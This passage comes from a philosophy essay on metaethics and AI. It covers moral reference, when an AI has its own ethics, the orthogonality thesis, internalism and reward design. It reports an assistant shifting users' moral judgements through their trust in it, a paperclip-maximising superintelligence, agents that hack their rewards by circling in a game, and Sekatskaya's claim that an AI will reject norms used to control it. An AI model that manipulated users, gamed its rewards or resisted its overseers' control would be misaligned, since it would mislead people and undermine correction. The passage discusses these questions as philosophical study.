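The time matters as well, because AI systems can change how people use moral words. Spizzirri gives the example of an AI assistant trained to ask for consent before it acts, where consent means explicit approval. Later, people trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would otherwise have refused, and it is no longer clear that explicit approval is enough. If people go on to call this arrangement good, they may have learned something or the assistant may have influenced them. Boyd's condition depends on whether beliefs are becoming truer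 over time, so an AI that applies it has to tell these possibilities apart, a difficulty Golub's alien linguists also faced.

None of this matters if Chappell is right that what moral words refer to does not depend on which world is actual or who is speaking. Ida and the AI would then be talking about the same thing, provided they shared the concept.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks when an AI would have its own ethics and not just its designers'. On Lu's working definition, it would have to derive its own moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu compares an AI with only its designers' ethics to Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching through huge numbers of moves and scoring them by rules that people had written. An AI with its own ethics would be more like AlphaGo, which found strategies at Go that human experts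 then studied and adopted. An AI that only repeats its designers' moral views gives us no reason to put its use of "right" at the centre. One that met Lu's conditions might have its own use of the word, and we would then have to ask whether its word and ours referred to the same property.

### Knowing what is right and acting on it

An AI that had worked out what is right might still do something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. Critics such as Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reply that a system with superhuman intelligence should also be excellent at moral reasoning and able to reconsider its goals. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answers that a system able to reconsider its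 goals may not want to. The paperclip maker could write outstanding papers on ethics and still have no reason to change its goal, since doing so would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

Olle Häggström has suggested another route from knowledge to good behaviour. If there are objective moral truths a superintelligence could know, and if sincerely judging that one ought to do something always motivates one to do it, then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Both assumptions are fairly popular among metaethicists. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgement is inherently connected to motivation.

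Dung replies that this second view, called internalism, concerns what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics always gives the correct answer about what people ought to do but is never moved by it. Strong internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor genuinely judges that people ought to do these things. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply only that it had not made a sincere moral judgement.

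This fits the derivation from D1. An AI that reasoned its way to "Ana acted rightly" could believe it without being moved by it, as Jackson and Pettit allowed. To make it act on the belief, its designers would also have to give it the goal of doing what is right, because the derivation could not produce that goal. An AI that had the goal could then use the derivation to work out what to do.

People sometimes change their final goals after moral reflection, and Dung considers whether an AI might do the same. The answer may depend on how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to earn as much reward as possible, and researchers can choose almost any rule for giving rewards. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by going round in circles instead of playing as the game's designers intended. Dung concludes that a superintelligence built by similar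 methods could have dangerous goals, but leaves open whether every reward rule could produce such wide-ranging abilities.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful that an AI might come to share our values by discovering the same moral truths. But she thinks this will fail if people also try to control the AI by force, because it will not willingly follow norms that others use to suppress it. This is a prediction about what would motivate the AI, and it could be true or false of an AI that knows everything in D1.
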